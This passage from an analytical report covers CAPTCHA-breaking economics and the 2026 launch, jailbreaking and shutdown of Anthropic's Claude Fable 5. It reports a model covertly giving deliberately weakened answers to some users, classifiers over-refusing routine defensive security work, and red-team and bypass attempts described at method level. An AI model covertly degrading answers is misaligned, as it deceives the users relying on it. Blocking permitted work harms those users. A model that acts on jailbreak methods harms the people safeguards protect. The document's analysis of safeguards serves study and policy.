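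In September 2002, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, found a more general attack. Robinson reported success rates of more than 80% on the easy version and about 20% on the hard one. By the time Mori and Malik published *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* in 2003, the rates had risen to 92% and 33%.

The public code helped the attackers, who used it to generate 200 easy puzzles with known answers. They adjusted one of their two methods on nine of these puzzles and tested it on the other 191, of which it solved 158. They also knew that every answer came from a list of 561 words, which let them discard most wrong guesses.

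Without the code, they could have collected puzzles from Yahoo's registration page and typed in the answers. At 12 seconds each, 200 puzzles would have taken 40 minutes. Rebuilding the word list would have taken longer. If every word were equally likely, they would have needed about 3,900 puzzles on average to see all 561 words, or roughly 13 hours of typing. Publishing the design therefore saved them a couple of days' work at most, much less than it took to invent the attack.

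The benefit to AI was real but limited. A year before the break, Malik and a former student had developed the underlying method for recognising objects in general. Gimpy gave Mori and Malik a reason to make it fast enough for a large set of words, and a practically unlimited supply of test images.

Microsoft's Asirra broke the inventors' rule about public data, because it depended on attackers not having the labelled photographs it used. These came from a collection of three million belonging to the pet-adoption site Petfinder. The test showed users 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues report that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision.

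Microsoft's researchers introduced Asirra in about March 2007 at a company showcase that The Spokesman-Review covered. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a program that could tell a cat from a dog 82.7% of the time, enough to get all 12 photographs right in 10.3% of challenges. Golle compared this with a lower estimate in the designers' paper, 0.2%, which corresponds to getting about 60% of single photographs right. The secret database had prevented attackers from looking up the answers, but Golle's program didn't need to, because it judged each picture by its colours and textures.

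| | Gimpy, easy version | Asirra |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers kept secret | The random input | The random input and the labelled photographs |
| Strong published attack | September 2002 | March 2008 |
| Time since the test became public | Up to two years | About one year |
| Success rate of the attack | Over 80%, later 92% | 10.3% |

The partly secret design lasted about half as long, but this is very little evidence about the effect of secrecy. Even if secrecy made no difference, the more secret of two designs would still be broken first half the time. The tests also used different problems, and Golle could draw on five more years of progress in computing. These are only the published attacks, so a spammer could have broken either test earlier and kept quiet.

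The result also depends on what counts as a break. If a 10% success rate is enough, Baird and Chew had already broken Gimpy. Asirra could still be repaired after a program solved 10.3% of its challenges, since requiring two in a row would have cut the program's success rate to about 1% while 99% of people still passed. Golle thought that limits on repeated attempts could keep Asirra usable. Requiring several puzzles in a row would not have saved Gimpy, because Yahoo would have needed 28 to bring a program with a 92% success rate below 10%, and a person who solved 99% of puzzles would have failed at least one of the 28 about a quarter of the time.

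### Solvers for hire

Spammers could get past CAPTCHAs without better software by using companies that paid people to solve the puzzles. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied these companies. The researchers sent puzzles to eight of the services for up to about four months, signed up as workers at two of the sites that supplied the labour, and interviewed the owner of a service they had tested.

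Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. Workers had earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 some earned only $0.50, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to countries such as China, India and Bangladesh. The median answer took 14 seconds. At all but one of the services, 86–89% of the answers were correct.

Software had much more trouble keeping up with new puzzles. In October 2008, a $540 spamming program called Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forum systems. The makers of those systems changed their puzzles, and by August 2009 Xrumer's developer had added a connection to human solvers. Another program, aimed at reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied puzzles to many websites, solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. The program became publicly known on 15 December 2009. By 24 January 2010, reCAPTCHA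 was using new puzzles, and as of June nobody had updated the program to solve them.

Motoyama and colleagues worked out why this made software a bad investment. A solver that cost $10,000 to develop would have to produce 20 million correct answers before it became cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand. The whole industry could solve about a million puzzles a day, so a service with a tenth of the market would need 200 days, even if all its customers wanted the same kind of puzzle solved. But reCAPTCHA had responded in 40 days or less. The owner they interviewed had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time".

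People adapted to new puzzles more easily. Microsoft put Asirra on one of its own websites on 8 December 2009, and by 17 January one service was offering to solve Asirra challenges for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. The service's workers got 46.5% of them right.

At that price, there was little point in keeping Asirra's database secret. Each challenge showed 12 photographs, so an attacker who saw 750,000 random challenges would see about 95% of a collection of three million. Paying people to label the photographs would cost about $3,000, plus the cost of correcting their mistakes.

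Rapid repairs had therefore defeated the software but had not stopped the attacks. This was a kind of displacement in which the attackers changed their method rather than their target.

### When an attacker still profits

A CAPTCHA that anybody can pay to get past may still be useful, because it adds a cost to each attempt. In the attacker model described earlier, it raises c. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a spammer who needs a new e-mail account for each batch of messages. If a message earns v on average, the site closes the account after n messages and a solved puzzle costs s, the profit from each account is

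nv − s

An earlier study estimated that pharmaceutical spam earned about $0.00001 a message. At $1 per thousand puzzles, each puzzle costs $0.001, so a spammer who needs one puzzle per account breaks even after 100 messages from that account. If the site closes accounts after 1,000 messages, 1,000 accounts bring in $10 and cost $1. If it closes them after 50, they bring in 50 cents and the spammer loses money.

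Late and wrong answers raise the spammer's cost. If the spammer pays $2 per thousand answers and only 70% are usable, a thousand usable answers cost $2.86, and the break-even point rises to 286 messages. The income figure comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam, so the exact numbers matter less than the method.

Under this arrangement, the website's other defences only have to act before the spammer breaks even, so they can miss some fake accounts. Google, for example, had started asking for confirmation by text message after several registrations from the same address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, but by 2010 they were hard to find at any price.

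Higher costs mostly drive out small or inefficient attackers. The owner of the solving service had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them accounted for 75% of his traffic. A CAPTCHA that deterred all the others would have cut his traffic by only a quarter.

### From puzzles to behaviour

By 2014, programs could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, and Google, which runs reCAPTCHA, was already moving away from using it as a test. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, describes how the newer tests work. A script on the web page records the visitor's behavior, including mouse movements, and sends it to the CAPTCHA company. The company calculates how likely the visitor is to be a bot and reports the result to the website. Some visitors only have to tick a box saying they aren't a robot. Since 2018, one version of reCAPTCHA has had no puzzle at all.

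This made CAPTCHAs much less public in the original sense. Attackers can study the script, but the company calculates the score on its own computers. The visitor's browser never receives the score, only a code that the website uses to request it. The company can change its scoring rules without telling anybody, as an AI developer can with a classifier.

More secrecy doesn't seem to have made CAPTCHAs expensive to beat. Nguyen and colleagues found that solving services charged $1 to $4 per thousand for the newer kind, close to 2010 prices. The services had learned to make a worker's browser look as if it were visiting the target site. The researchers posed as workers on two of the services for 92 days and recorded 425,257 attempts against 1,417 websites. About 60% targeted Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts, and others were made to get concert tickets or visa appointments.

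In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared them with the best published results for programs:

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
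| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is rough because the results for programs come from separate papers and the human accuracy for text measures how often people agreed with each other. Even so, a test that programs pass more often than people do no longer meets the inventors' definition of a CAPTCHA.

A CAPTCHA also costs honest users more than it costs attackers. For someone whose time is worth $10 an hour, a 15-second puzzle costs about 4 cents, roughly 40 times what an attacker pays at $1 per thousand puzzles. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started a series of CAPTCHAs gave up before the end, although they were being paid.

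### AI agents in 2026

AI has changed the economics that kept software out of the CAPTCHA-solving market in 2010. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026; abstract quoted in Schneier 2026, *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*) describes a system that combines a fast program, which recognises only the kinds of picture it was trained on, with a slower general AI model that can handle unfamiliar puzzles. The general model's answers become training examples for the fast program. Together they solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types, and the fast program usually learned a new type after one or two encounters, without human help.

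A website can alter its pictures to confuse the fast program, and in one test this cut the program's accuracy to zero. The alterations didn't affect the general model, so attackers could retrain the fast program on the general model's answers. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered every time. Motoyama and colleagues had assumed that each change to a puzzle would force attackers to pay a skilled programmer again. If retraining is automatic, a monthly change no longer gives the website much of an advantage.

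General-purpose agents can still fail at simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model, available only to selected users, that had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired. One transcript can't show how often this happens, and an attacker who wanted thousands of solved puzzles would probably use a specialised solver anyway.

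Telling people and programs apart is also becoming less useful. A hotel website that blocks all programs, for example, loses bookings made by AI agents for real customers. *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs* (Luis A., July 2026) reported that the web security company Cloudflare was working with major browsers on an open standard meant to let visitors, whether people or authorised agents, prove that they aren't malicious without giving up their privacy. This would be closer to a password than to a CAPTCHA, because it wouldn't rely on a task that computers can't do.

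### How far the comparison goes

A CAPTCHA can fail fairly often and still be useful. If bots make 100,000 attempts to register and 1% succeed, the website gets 1,000 unwanted accounts, which it can close when they start sending spam. If a model's safeguards failed for 1% of 100,000 requests for help with weapons, the model would give 1,000 dangerous answers that the developer couldn't take back, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

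Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out a related advantage of CAPTCHAs over encryption. When somebody breaks a CAPTCHA, websites can switch to another problem, and the attack doesn't affect past registrations. An encrypted message, by contrast, may have to stay secret for years. Instructions for a weapon are more like the encrypted message, because they remain dangerous long after the developer has fixed the classifier.

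CAPTCHAs also give the defender the easier job. Motoyama and colleagues note that in most contests over computer security, attackers produce new variations and defenders have to recognise them. With CAPTCHAs the roles are reversed, which is why reCAPTCHA could defeat a solver so quickly. Jailbreaks follow the usual pattern, since attackers reword their requests and the classifier has to recognise them. The success of quick repairs against CAPTCHA-solving software in 2010 is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work against jailbreaks.

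Checking a request twice with the same classifier adds little protection, because the classifier will probably make the same mistake both times. A second CAPTCHA, by contrast, contains a new puzzle. To gain much from a second check, a developer would need another classifier that fails on different requests.

AI safeguards have one advantage over CAPTCHAs, which is that attackers would find it harder to hire a person to get around them. Designers made CAPTCHAs easy for people, so almost anybody can solve one, and an attacker can pay someone a tenth of a cent to do it. Few people could replace an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and an attacker who approached one of them would risk being reported to the police.

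The economic lesson from CAPTCHAs applies best to misuse that is profitable only on a large scale, such as spam. A spammer who earns $0.00001 a message would have to send 5.8 million messages to recover the $58 that FAR.AI estimated for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Someone planning an attack with a weapon might need only a few good answers, and $58 is unlikely to deter them.

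## The launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made all four kinds of announcement. It said the model had new safeguards, described how they worked, reported how well they had performed in tests, and warned that some jailbreaks would probably get through. By the evening of 12 June, a well-known jailbreaker had claimed a bypass, AI researchers had pushed Anthropic to change one of the safeguards, and a US government order had led the company to take the model offline.

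Anthropic presented the safeguards as the reason it could release Fable 5. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, to a limited group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was the first model of that class released to the general public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners.

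In the launch post, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It also wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that it expected motivated attackers. It aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### What the testing covered

Most of the 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing that the company cited at launch apparently went into attacking a different model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows. In the public part of the bounty, people attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. Only the much smaller private part used Fable 5 itself. These were the main tests before launch:

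| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
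| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method and about five trying another | An attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |

Anthropic listed several weaknesses in the bounty. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and vetting limited how many people attacked Fable 5 directly.

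Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to devise a new one that did. The safeguards were apparently better at stopping existing attacks than new ones invented by specialists. The institute warned against using that time to compare the safeguards' strength with that of other models' safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. The institute was still making progress when Anthropic released the model.

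Anthropic also forecast in the system card, but not in the launch post, that the cybersecurity classifiers would last "several days" under continuous attack by top experts. That would discourage most hobbyists, who seldom spend more than an afternoon on an attack, but a well-funded criminal group could easily afford a week of expert work. Readers can't tell from the phrase "robust enough" which of these attackers the safeguards would stop.

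The launch post and the system card also defined a universal jailbreak differently. A footnote to the launch post described one as letting a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Under the system card's definition, a jailbreak only had to unblock most cybersecurity tasks.

### Pliny's claim

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 giving useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told the press that he hadn't jailbroken its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said he had coaxed the model past its own refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers had kept working. It also said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only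 general, publicly available information.

Pliny and Anthropic were using "jailbreak" in different senses. If it means getting past any safeguard, Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5, because training a model to refuse is a safeguard. But his method may not have met Anthropic's definition, which covered only methods that got past its core protections and gave real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

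Fable 5's design made the screenshots harder to interpret. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so a screenshot could show an answer from Opus 4.8 even though the safeguard had worked. This may explain the answers that Anthropic said weren't from Fable 5. The new classifiers didn't cover psychological manipulation, however, so Fable 5's own refusals were probably the main protection against those requests.

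Anthropic had the records needed to settle the matter, and said a review of recent use had found nobody getting truly dangerous content. Outsiders could not verify this. They can be fairly confident that Pliny got Fable 5 to answer some questions it had been inclined to refuse, because Anthropic conceded this in its reply. His claim is little help in judging whether the announcement increased attacker effort, because he would very likely have attacked such a prominent model anyway.

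### The safeguard users couldn't see

A bigger row that week was about answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened in Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of the system card. The hidden limit applied to requests for help with developing frontier AI, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original. In it, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

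The limit affected a tiny share of traffic overall, but it could have affected a few customers heavily. If all the affected traffic had come from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). The share would be lower if those organisations sent more requests than average.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it didn't want to help other developers build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. Because the limit was hidden, rivals got no sign that an attempt had failed. Publishing the policy gave up part of that advantage, since anyone who read page 13 would know to be suspicious.

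Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described a backlash that began within hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the covert limit appalling, and Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The critics included people who normally support AI safety work and at least one former Anthropic employee. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It revised the system card on 11 June. Requests that triggered the limit now went to an Opus model, and users of Anthropic's apps received a notice when this happened.

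The hidden limit reduced trust because users couldn't tell deliberately poor answers from mistakes. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 1,000 questions, of which 100 trigger the limit and get poor answers. If the model also answers 5% of the other 900 badly by mistake, the engineer receives 145 poor answers, 69% of them deliberate. Another engineer, whose questions never trigger the limit, gets poor answers only by mistake. Neither engineer knows whether they have triggered the limit, so both have reason to suspect every poor answer.

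Some of the distrust spread to safeguards that Anthropic hadn't hidden. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Someone who accepts that argument will also be less inclined to believe a company's reasons for blocking biology questions.

Keeping Fable 5's limit secret was much harder to defend than hiding monitoring, which Swire compared to a camera, because the limit changed what honest users received and monitoring doesn't. But Anthropic warned that making the limit visible might mean more false alarms for users while it refined the new classifiers.

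### Amazon's report and the shutdown

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials to say its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

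The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for a little over three days, which was too short to test Anthropic's forecast that the classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack.

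The order and the shutdown are well established, but the government and Anthropic disagree about what led to them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and that officials wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

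The Executive Brief also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Semafor did not name its sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion is correct, it is the most important evidence about attackers in the episode, but nobody has published enough to check it.

### How serious the finding was

Katie Moussouris, who set up bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Claude models some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws when asked directly. It then helped with a request that she considered ordinary defensive work, though the researchers needed several manual steps to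 turn the results into test scripts. She did not consider this a bypass, and she thought that blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the research. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't seen the paper, so their signatures are little evidence of what it showed. The signers could speak from experience about Fable 5 itself, though. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that other leading models were about as good at such work, and that Fable 5 had become a joke among security staff on launch day because it blocked so many basic defensive tasks.

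Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave nobody a new ability. It is weaker evidence about the method, because the researchers had chosen flaws they already knew about. The same kind of request might have led Fable 5 to an undiscovered flaw that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to the Mythos class. It also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

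According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic had said at launch that jailbreaks would happen, so one shouldn't have been a surprise. But Anthropic and the government hadn't agreed beforehand on how much a jailbreak would have to unlock to justify withdrawing the model. Admitting that a safeguard has limits gives a developer little protection if officials treat the first reported failure as proof that the safeguard doesn't work.

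Strong claims about the model's abilities may have mattered as much as claims about its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. The same finding about a less celebrated model might have led only to a bug report.

### The repair and its cost

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had prepared this fix within about 18 days of the order, compared with ten weeks for the PHP flaws. But the 99% applies to the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions.

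Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even a small increase can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique to cause harm, and the new classifier wrongly blocks one extra harmless request in 1,000. It would then block about 100 extra harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

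In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that Fable 5's oversensitive safeguards were slowing down defenders, as she had predicted. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so organisations that didn't qualify for Mythos 5 had to do some of their defensive work with a weaker model. She expected other American developers to adopt similar safeguards to avoid being singled out.

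Anthropic said the behaviour it had blocked was routine defensive work. Publicity had led the company to quickly fix a weakness it considered minor, and the fix caused false alarms for people doing ordinary programming. Staff who spent those weeks on the new classifier may have had less time for more dangerous attacks, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute was developing when Fable 5 launched. In the following days, Anthropic also published a list of what the classifiers block and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and opened a programme for reporting them.

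### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic spent the rest of the summer reducing false alarms. It narrowed Fable 5's broad biology classifier by rewriting the rules behind it with expert advice and retraining it on new examples. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August that these changes had cut biology blocks by about 85%, though the classifier still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be used to cause harm.

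Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on biology and medicine, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure probably repeats the August change, because Anthropic gave the new model the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. One company founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

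The cybersecurity rules had changed more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that all users may now ask the model to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Less than three months earlier, a report about Fable 5 finding flaws in source code had led to a shutdown. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

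Loosening the rules didn't noticeably weaken the safeguards against more serious attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the new model without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions, its testers did get a complete working attack by having a less capable model supply the critical parts. These results suggest that many of the false alarms at Fable 5's launch added little security, and that users had to put up with them because Anthropic hadn't finished the safeguard.

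Anthropic also changed what it reported. At Fable 5's launch, it said testers had found no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of either model, and gave as an example a universal jailbreak that is easy to obtain and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that only a specialist could find and use might not count as critical, so the second statement rules out fewer undisclosed weaknesses than the first.

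### Who was reacting

Most of what happened after the launch was a reaction by people who weren't trying to misuse the model:

| Event | Who reacted | Evidence that attackers tried harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny's screenshots | A hobbyist jailbreaker | Weak, since he would probably have tried anyway |
| The row over hidden limits | AI researchers, developers and the press | None |
| Amazon's report | Researchers at a company that invests in Anthropic | Unclear, since their hours and reasons are unknown |
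| The export controls | The US government, after calls from Amazon and other companies | None |
| Suspected use by a group linked to China | Possibly a serious attacker | Unconfirmed |
| Complaints about false alarms | Security staff and other customers | None |

Amazon's researchers had a working method within about two days of the launch, but the timing doesn't show that the launch post provoked them. They also tested Mythos and Opus, which looks more like a comparison of models than a response to the post. Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers, so it has a good reason to check the model whatever Anthropic says about its safeguards.

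Anthropic hasn't published a count of jailbreak attempts for launch week, and it may no longer have the records to make one. It requires Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days and says it then deletes the data in almost all cases. Most conversations from before the shutdown would therefore have been deleted by about 12 July, though the company may have counted the attempts before then or kept some conversations for an investigation.

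When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the underlying model was the same as in June, but far more people had heard that somebody had got past its defences. This offered a chance to separate interest in a new model from interest in its safeguards. If a larger share of users had attempted jailbreaks than on 9–12 June, that would have suggested that the publicity attracted attackers. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some people might have given up on Fable 5 during the shutdown and others might have come back only to test the new classifier.

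The August change to the biology classifier would suit the comparison between biology and cybersecurity described earlier, because Anthropic announced it without releasing a new model and described changes only to biology. But the analysis would need to correct for the changed classifier, or the 85% fall in blocks would make it look as though attackers had lost interest.

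## What to publish, what to withhold and when

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide several times how much to say about Fable 5's safeguards. It had faced a similar decision a year earlier about the classifiers it used to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes those classifiers but is a redacted version of a longer internal document.

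The company said the internal version had more detail on proprietary matters, unfinished analyses and things that could help attackers. Readers can't tell which reason applies to which omission. Only the risk of helping attackers is a security reason, so a sceptic could suspect that some omissions protect the company more than the public.

Even so, the public version reveals a lot. Anthropic listed its layers of defence, including contractors who watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen logins. It estimated that the people who passed all eight levels of its public demo each spent at least 33 hours on it, and 50 on average. It said it could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, while a redesign would take weeks or months. It also admitted that its protection was weaker where an attacker needed only a little guidance.

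### Who needs each detail

A developer can ask of each detail who needs it and what an attacker would do with it. The last column of this table is a suggested default, not an industry rule:

| Detail | Who needs it | What an attacker gains | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Anyone it might block | Very little, since refusals reveal it | At launch |
| Its purpose | Users, regulators | Almost nothing | At launch |
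| Blocked categories | Professionals whose work overlaps with misuse | Fewer wasted requests | At launch |
| Test results | Customers, regulators | An estimate of the effort required | At launch, with the test's limits |
| Design | Researchers, other developers | A starting point for new methods | In outline at launch, in detail later |
| Thresholds | Auditors | A score to stay under | Privately |
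| Known failures | Developers with the same weakness | A shortcut until the repair | After the repair |

Test results published without caveats can mislead customers. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in its products might be easier to break than those in its public demo, because they were smaller and it wanted them to raise fewer false alarms. Leaving out that warning would have hidden little from attackers, who can try the real product.

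Hardly anyone outside the company can use a classifier's exact threshold, the score at which it blocks a request, except to get around it. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that Fable 5's safety margin was larger than that of earlier models, but did not publish the thresholds. That was enough for customers to understand why the model refused more often. An auditor would still need the thresholds, since a developer could loosen a classifier after launch without changing anything it had published.

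Some facts are useful to both attackers and regulators. Anthropic lets certain vetted customers use its models without the weapons classifiers, and it lists misuse of these exemptions as one way an attacker might get help. Publishing the policy gives attackers more reason to steal those customers' logins, but a regulator who didn't know about the exemptions would overestimate how much the classifiers protect. A developer can resolve most of this conflict by publishing the policy and keeping the customers' names private.

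### Fable 5's block list

The list that Anthropic published in July 2026 divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the prohibited category, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, often gets through, but the classifiers block a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. The benign category includes debugging and installing patches.

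Anthropic also listed activities that these classifiers don't cover, including scams without malicious software, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers block some of these activities.

An attacker could have worked out most of what is on the list by sending test requests. The list has 35 entries in four categories, so testing each entry ten times would take 350 requests. Many of those would be for prohibited things, and the attacker might lose several accounts. The list saves attackers that trouble, but it doesn't show them how to get a prohibited request through.

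Security staff gain more. If Fable 5 refuses to help them install a patch, they now know the refusal is a mistake and not a policy, and they can complain. They can also check before buying access whether the model is meant to do their kind of work.

The boundary is still hard to apply in one important case, searches for software flaws. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find and allow searches for the rest, but users can't know which kind their software contains until something finds it. The boundary will also move whenever a competitor releases a better model, so Anthropic would have to keep updating the classifiers even if Fable 5 never changed.

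### What the law requires

Some of these decisions are no longer entirely up to developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* became law in September 2025. The law firm ZwillGen says it requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, to publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. They can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Summaries for models that a company uses only internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

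New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows similar redactions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a developer must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the full text for five years. A general notice like the one in Anthropic's 2025 report might satisfy this, or regulators might want a reason for each redaction. Individual reasons would be much more useful to readers and would reveal very little to attackers.

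New York changed who could see developers' full safety protocols while it was rewriting the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that would have given the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted protocols and required an independent audit every year. Under the final law, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

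A duty to keep the full text helps an investigator after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't by itself get anyone to question a redaction while people are using the model. The new office could do that, since it has the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety reports, and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can omit anything that would weaken a safeguard.

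New York's law also requires developers to publish the transparency report no later than they release the model, so they can't stay silent until a safeguard is mature. But the report's basic contents, such as the release date and intended uses, reveal almost nothing about how a classifier works, so developers can still hold back the design for a few weeks.

### When publicity raises the severity score

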